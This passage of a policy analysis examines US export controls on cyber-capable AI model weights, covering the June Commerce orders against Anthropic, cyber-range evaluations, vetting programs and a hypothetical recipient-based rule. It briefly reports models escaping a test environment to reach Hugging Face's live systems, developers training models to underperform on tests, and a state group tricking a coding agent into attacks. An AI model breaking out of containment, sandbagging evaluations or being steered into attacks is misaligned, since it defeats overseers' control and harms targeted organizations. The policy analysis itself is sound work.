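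The June 26 letter was closer to ACE because it allowed access for named recipients. But under ACE, a recipient outside the restricted classes is eligible even if BIS does not know of it, whereas the letter made a foreign recipient ineligible unless Commerce had put it on the list. A list is easier for a company to apply, since Anthropic did not have to investigate whether a customer belonged to a government or a favored industry. However, an organization that is not on the list has no condition it can meet to be added.

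A list also works better for a product with few customers. Commerce could review about 100 organizations for Mythos 5 in two weeks, but it could not have done the same for the users of Fable 5. Lutnick removed the Fable 5 requirement for everyone.

The government had not published its criteria, so other developers could not tell whether their models were at risk of a similar order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies two tests the government might have been applying. Under the first, it would control a model only if the model gives an adversary something new. Under the second, it would control any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival models have it too.

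Anthropic relied on the narrower test when it argued that weaker models could reproduce the findings. Hoefer thinks the broader test is also worth considering, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That argument is strongest for weights, since a recipient keeps the file, and weaker for a hosted model, since the developer can close an account or turn the model off, as Anthropic did within hours.

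Hoefer also notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates frontier models before release. The government therefore had a way to measure cyber abilities, but it had published no standard for which test results would lead to a restriction.

The letter's great advantage was that it let Commerce act in one evening. Almost eight years passed between the Wassenaar decision on surveillance tools and the rule that created ACE, which would be far too slow for a model that put a dangerous new ability in foreign hands. But Commerce could have acted just as quickly without using nationality as the test. Lutnick could have written a letter that applied only to governments in Group D and private users in D:1 and D:5 countries. Anthropic would still have had to work out which customers those were, and it might have disabled the models anyway, but most of its foreign customers and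 staff would have been eligible under the rule.

### Release at the government's request

On June 26, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

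The OpenAI release bears on the suspicion that the administration had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in conflict. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Rozenshtein reported in mid-June that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Two weeks later, it was asking OpenAI to hold back a model too, which suggests that the concern about cyber abilities was at least partly genuine. But Anthropic had received an order with penalties attached, not just a request.

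Officials were meanwhile preparing a more regular process. An executive order of June 2 had called for developers to cooperate voluntarily with the government before releasing advanced models, and for a formal way to assess the models' cyber abilities. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it, so the public and developers outside the process can't compare its criteria with ACE's.

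The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in practice. It argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licensing system. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of a statute. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

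The administration's answer is in the June 2 executive order, which states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass also defended the handling of Anthropic's case when the second letter came out, citing how quickly the government had worked to protect both security and American leadership in AI.

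The clause in the executive order is a weak answer to the charge because it limits only what that section authorizes. It does not affect the export control statute, which Lutnick had used. The framework can therefore be formally voluntary even though a developer that refuses a request knows that Commerce can require a license the same evening. The charge still goes somewhat too far if it implies a settled system, because the public evidence consists of one order that lasted 18 days, one delayed launch and a framework that outsiders have not seen.

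Commerce could publish an ordinary rule instead. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know which models the government wanted to control without having to wait for a letter. BIS would still have to decide which recipients needed a license, and whether the control applied only to copies of the weights or also to use of a model on someone else's server.

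## What a recipient-based rule for cyber-capable weights would need

No US agency has proposed a version of License Exception ACE for model weights. Some published ideas could form part of one, including Mayer Brown's suggestion of a temporary listing and the storage conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule. A hypothetical rule can fill the remaining gaps by adapting ACE's own conditions. This rule is meant to test the idea, and no government or company has proposed it.

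The hypothetical rule covers copies of weights that someone sends abroad. It leaves out foreign customers' use of a hosted model, because Commerce's authority over that use is disputed and the developer can cut off those customers itself.

### Defining the item

A recipient-based rule needs to define which model weights it covers. Without that definition, a university would have to investigate the foreign recipient of a model that sorts photographs.

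BIS could define the controlled item by what it was designed to do, as it does in 4D004. That definition might cover GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialized security models that OpenAI offers to approved organizations. But it would probably miss GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that broke into the UK government's hardest simulated company network.

BIS could instead name models, as Commerce did in June. A list is precise, but it can leave out equally capable rivals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites skeptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Lists also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's help page on security access names 12 of the company's models, and anyone who fine-tunes a copy of one creates another model that isn't on any list.

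Mayer Brown suggests a temporary listing, 0Y521, which would let BIS act before it negotiates a permanent entry, but BIS would still have to describe the item. BIS used this category in 2020 for software that finds objects in satellite images. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the listing covered only software that met four criteria, including a graphical interface and a particular way of training a neural network. The paper also cites a demonstration in which someone adapted a general-purpose image model to satellite images using only open-source software. A listing for hacking models written the same way would be just as easy to avoid.

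An 0Y521 listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. This time limit would suit cyber-capable models, because the tests that could define them go out of date in months.

### Using cyber evaluations as the trigger

The remaining option is to define the item by what a model can do in a hacking test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called ranges and measures how far a model gets in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all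 its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. The model's fastest run used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

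The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results overstate what a member of the public could do with the hosted versions. But testing without safeguards is right for an export rule on weights, because someone who holds a copy can fine-tune away its refusals and, as Henderson and colleagues note, can remove a separate safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

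The tests also leave out things that real attackers face. No security team was watching Zero Energy, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 explains. In The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. A model that passes might therefore fail against a well-defended bank. This is acceptable for a trigger, which only selects the models whose recipients an exporter must check. After a false alarm, the exporter would often have to do some investigation but could still make the sale.

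Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges in one suite, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. On a second suite, its average success rate was 59 percent. The token budget matters too. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit. For scores to be meaningful, BIS would have to specify both the test and the token budget.

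The rule would also have to specify how many attempts a model gets at a test. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. But at the 95 percent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 independent attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26 to 88 percent. If BIS covered every model that succeeded at least once in ten attempts, it would catch a model with a true rate of 10 percent only about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). More attempts would narrow these ranges, and at around $50 to a few hundred dollars each, they would add little to the cost of an advanced model.

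A capability test would keep covering the same ability as training gets more efficient, whereas a compute threshold would need adjusting. BIS would still need new tests to identify the strongest models, because the best ones had already completed the institute's earlier cyber ranges.

A developer that wanted to avoid the control could test its model carelessly or train it to do badly on the test. Government testers should therefore run the test themselves and keep its details private so that developers cannot train for it.

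The hypothetical rule covers any unpublished weights that reach a set level on a government-run cyber range when tested with safeguards off and a fixed budget. It also covers unpublished weights trained specifically to attack systems, whatever their score, because a small model could write excellent exploits without being able to take over a whole network. BIS could put both definitions in an 0Y521 entry and revise them before the entry lapses.

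### Governments, firms and hosting companies

Under ACE, a recipient outside the restricted classes is eligible by default. That default is generous for weights, because one copy can be used for any purpose. A French ministry could use the same file to test its own network and to break into suspects' phones. ACE's bar on unauthorized use would rarely help, because the exporter would seldom learn of the break-ins.

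The hypothetical rule lets governments outside Groups D and E receive weights if they give the United States a written assurance about how they will use and store the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a similar idea. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS "strongly encouraged" companies from the middle tier of countries to obtain a government-to-government assurance before applying for large numbers of chips. A government that broke its assurance would risk losing access to future models, though the assurance itself does not prevent misuse.

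ACE tests private firms by location, which suits weights poorly because a Chinese security company's German subsidiary could send the weights to its parent in one file transfer. The hypothetical rule instead goes by where the firm and its ultimate parent are headquartered, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. It also extends ACE's 25 percent test for government ownership to every kind of firm. Tracing ownership takes work, but far fewer companies would need a copy of a frontier model than buy hacking tools.

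ACE's favorable treatment of banks, insurers and hospitals fits model weights poorly. A private bank in Kazakhstan could get much of the protection it needs from a hosted model without holding the weights, so the hypothetical rule requires a license to send it a copy. This would hurt a bank whose regulator bars it from sending network data abroad, and BIS could consider such cases individually.

Hosting companies are the hardest class of recipient because they receive weights in order to serve other people. A host in India might be acceptable itself but have customers who are not. A chip rule in the Federal Register (2026) addresses a similar problem by requiring the company that receives the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The hypothetical rule gives a host the same duty for the weights. The host may offer the model with reduced safeguards only to customers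 that would themselves be eligible, and must keep the developer's full safeguards for everyone else.

In effect, this extends the rule to some hosted use through a condition on the export of the weights, so it does not depend on the claim that each customer's request is an export. It also divides responsibility sensibly, because the exporter checks the host and the host checks its customers. In June the whole burden fell on Anthropic, and businesses that reached its models through major cloud platforms also lost access, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

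The classes for a copy of the weights would then be:

- governments outside Groups D and E, with a written assurance
- private firms with no headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:1, D:5 or Group E country, and no Group D government holding 25 percent or more of the votes
- hosts that meet the conditions for private firms and screen their own customers

All three would also have to meet security duties, and everyone else would need a license.

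### What trusted-access programs show about vetting

Anthropic and OpenAI already vet organizations before giving them fuller use of their models' hacking abilities. These programs give some idea of how vetting works, but they cover hosted models, so they do not test how well foreign companies would protect a copy of the weights.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first partners. The organizations added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

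New partners had to meet entry requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that in later rounds it would prioritize infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic was choosing recipients largely by what they protected, which resembles ACE's reason for favoring banks and hospitals.

In October, Anthropic opened a broader scheme to applicants. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work, and that approved teams can get fewer restrictions at one of three levels. Defense Access is for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organizations.

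The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks at different access levels. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users without approval, 46 for those with Defense Access, and none for those with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Anthropic can therefore give an incident responder less access than it gives a penetration tester. An exporter of weights can't do this reliably, because any recipient can remove the restrictions from its copy.

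OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for more advanced testing. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to approved business and enterprise organizations. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals must be adults, verify their identity with OpenAI and register a physical security key.

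Some of OpenAI's conditions would fit in an export rule. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, which is similar to ACE's ban on unauthorized use. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also limits the network addresses from which an approved organization can send requests. But OpenAI decides each case itself, and buying its products does not guarantee approval, so an applicant can't work out in advance whether it qualifies, whereas an exporter usually can under ACE.

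Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the real number to be at least five times higher.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. After the first update, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that details were missing, that the company was asking the public to trust it, and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. This may be partly because partners repair their own products privately. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that only the findings in open-source software are visible from outside.

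The numbers are reasonable evidence that vetted defenders make good use of these models, but they do not measure how many unsuitable applicants got through, so they are not evidence that vetting keeps attackers out. Some attackers have lied about their purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that got Anthropic's coding agent to work against about 30 organizations by claiming to be doing defensive testing. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 because the group was using a service that the company could monitor. The group could have avoided that monitoring if it had had its own copy of the weights.

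### Incident responders and software maintainers

ACE's incident response provisions would be dangerous if BIS applied them unchanged to model weights. A private company in China that received a copy of a frontier model to respond to an incident would still have the model after the incident was resolved.

The hypothetical carve-out therefore covers help from a model and allows a temporary copy of it. An American response firm can use a hosted model and send the victim the findings, which ACE already treats leniently. Some victims, such as a power company that has isolated its control systems from the internet, can't connect to an outside service. For them, the firm could bring an encrypted copy on its own machine, keep control of it throughout, and take it home afterward. License Exception TMP already lets penetration testers take their tools abroad on a laptop. BIS would have to exclude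 countries where the authorities might seize the machine.

Software maintainers have even less need for a copy. They need reports of flaws and, preferably, tested patches. Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans (Anthropic (2026)). The existing rule's cyber entries don't cover descriptions of flaws or working exploits, and the hypothetical rule wouldn't change that, even if a controlled model wrote them.

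Maintainers often lack time for the reports they already receive. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

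VulnCheck sells security services, and the record covers only part of Glasswing, so these figures do not show that the project failed. Anthropic said in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws, and in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A wider carve-out would do little about that, and BIS can help maintainers more by making sure its rule never delays a report or a patch.

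### Security duties for whoever holds a copy

ACE has no rules on how a customer stores a hacking platform. A thief who copied one would have one more tool, often for a limited set of known flaws, whereas someone who stole frontier weights could keep using them to find new flaws.

A recipient-based rule could start from the requirements published in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to CSIS, companies seeking that rule's broadest authorization for chips had to meet 19 requirements, including staff vetting, monitoring, record-keeping and secure disposal. The strictest concerned model weights and required companies to limit how fast data could leave and to allow access only through narrow interfaces.

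Such limits are useful because the files are large. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the machine could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the intruder would need 100 days, which would give the holder much longer to notice. Network limits would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, as Peter Williams did with code from Trenchant's isolated network. The holder would also have to control physical access to the machines and require two people for any copying.

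A holder also has to contain the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 accident in which OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If a leading developer can make this mistake, a less experienced foreign company can too.

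The hypothetical rule requires each holder to:

- keep the weights on isolated machines with limits on outgoing data
- log who uses them, and restrict staff access in the same way for all nationalities
- report any theft or escape to the exporter and BIS within a short fixed time
- get permission before passing on a copy
- pay for regular outside audits

The January chip rule sets a precedent for outside checks by requiring a qualified independent laboratory to examine shipments before export. Auditing a company abroad for years is much harder than examining a shipment once. BIS could penalize a holder that broke the rules or stop it from receiving later models, but the harm might already have occurred. The duties are therefore most credible for a few large hosts and government agencies that expect to need later models.

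### Alteration, theft and open publication

A recipient can change a model after receiving it. The EAR generally treat a modified design as a new item, so BIS would have to state that any model built by modifying controlled weights stays under the same restrictions unless a new test shows that it has lost the relevant ability. The holder could then fine-tune a copy for translation and comply by keeping the result in the same secure place. Training another model on the controlled model's outputs would be harder to cover, since the new model would contain none of the original weights.

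Researchers have tried to make models resist harmful changes. Henderson and colleagues trained a small language model to be hard to adapt for identifying people's gender but still useful for classifying their professions. The method largely worked in that small experiment. Hacking is a much harder case because attackers and software owners use mostly the same skills to find flaws.

A developer also can't recall or remotely fix a copy of the weights without the holder's cooperation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says it applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. It can add such improvements to a hosted model immediately, but a foreign holder of older weights could keep the weaker safeguards indefinitely.

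Theft or a leak can make the recipient classes irrelevant. In 2023, Meta gave its Llama model only to people who had applied and agreed to its terms, and someone still leaked it onto public file-sharing sites. The risk grows with the number of holders. If each of 5 holders had a 1 percent chance of a theft or leak in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 5 percent. With 100 holders, it would be 63 percent. ACE can work with thousands of shipments a year, but a rule for weights would have to keep the number of holders small.

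Open publication is a more basic problem because there is no recipient to check. Published weights are generally outside the EAR, so a developer could post online a model that it could not legally send to a company in China. CSIS warned that the AI Diffusion Rule gave countries outside the top tier a reason to favor open models, since published weights were not controlled. The hypothetical rule has the same weakness.

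BIS could end the exclusion for weights above a certain score, as it has for some published encryption software, but that would be a separate and much more contested decision. In July 2026, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, urged officials to tie safeguards to capability, users and deployment rather than to publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe both documents, note that the leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement when it first appeared. The defensive argument is sound but incomplete, because publication also gives attackers a copy that no developer can monitor.

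Foreign open-weight models limit what any American control can achieve. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights, completed the 32-step range once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. At the hardest part of exploit development, taking full control, it succeeded in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates the gap in hacking ability, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open model about three months behind on general benchmarks. If these gaps persist, a control on American weights would delay the spread of a given hacking ability by months rather than years. That delay is useful only if defenders use it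 to fix the flaws that the new models find.

### Allied objections to revocable access

Allied governments object that they cannot rely on a technology that Washington can take away. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe, though a longtime ally, built Galileo because it never fully trusted American assurances.

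The AI Diffusion Rule had already caused resentment by sorting allies into tiers. CSIS predicted bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy but were left out of the top tier. It also expected some middle-tier countries to rely more on open models and to develop their own AI systems, which would be less capable but independent of the United States.

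Published recipient classes partly answer the objection because they are more predictable than a letter that takes effect the same evening. A government could see in advance whether it was eligible and what it had to do. But BIS could still move a country to a different group or rewrite the rule, so the government would still be relying on Washington's restraint.

A better reply is that an ally with its own copy does not depend on continued access. The fact that nobody can recall weights may worry an American official, but it should reassure a French official who worries about a service being switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them, though they mainly have open models in mind. The hypothetical rule could go further by letting an eligible government keep its copy if BIS later restricts new exports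 to it, provided that it continues to meet the security duties.

That would still not give the ally the next model. At the current pace of progress, its copy might be well behind the best attackers' models within a year, and updates would still give the United States leverage. Washington might want to keep it, since an ally that expects updates has a reason to protect its copy.

The Galileo comparison also makes American models seem easier for allies to replace than they are. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a country that paid for one would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier. Few allies could afford that alone. They could more easily adopt Chinese open-weight models, which would reduce their dependence on Washington without paying to train their own. American developers have a commercial reason to oppose abrupt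 withdrawals, because they would lose foreign revenue, but that did not prevent the June order.

### Five transfers under three tests

Every transfer in the comparison below except the fourth involves a general-purpose model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and passes the hacking test. The fourth involves a small model that took 3 × 10^24 operations in total, including extra training to write exploits. In the first two columns, the threshold or score alone determines whether the exporter needs a license. These columns leave out exceptions for particular countries or customers, because those would themselves be recipient tests. The third column applies the hypothetical rule, which defines the item by the capability test and design purpose before it applies a recipient test.

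If the large model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train, none of the five would need a license under the compute threshold. The small model could also fall outside a test based only on capability if it wrote good exploits but could not plan an attack on a whole network.

| Transfer | Compute threshold of 10^26 | Capability test | Recipient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to a French government agency | License | License | No license, if the agency gives an assurance on use and meets the security duties |
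| Copy to a private bank in Kazakhstan, a D:1 country | License | License | License for a copy; hosted use remains open to the bank |
| Copy to an Indian cloud host | License | License | No license, if the host passes the ownership tests, screens its customers and meets the security duties |
| Small model tuned for attack, sent to a private Chinese firm | No license | License only if it reaches the set score | License, whatever its score |
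| Open publication of the large model | No license, because published weights are outside the EAR | No license, unless BIS ends that exclusion | No license, and no recipient to check |
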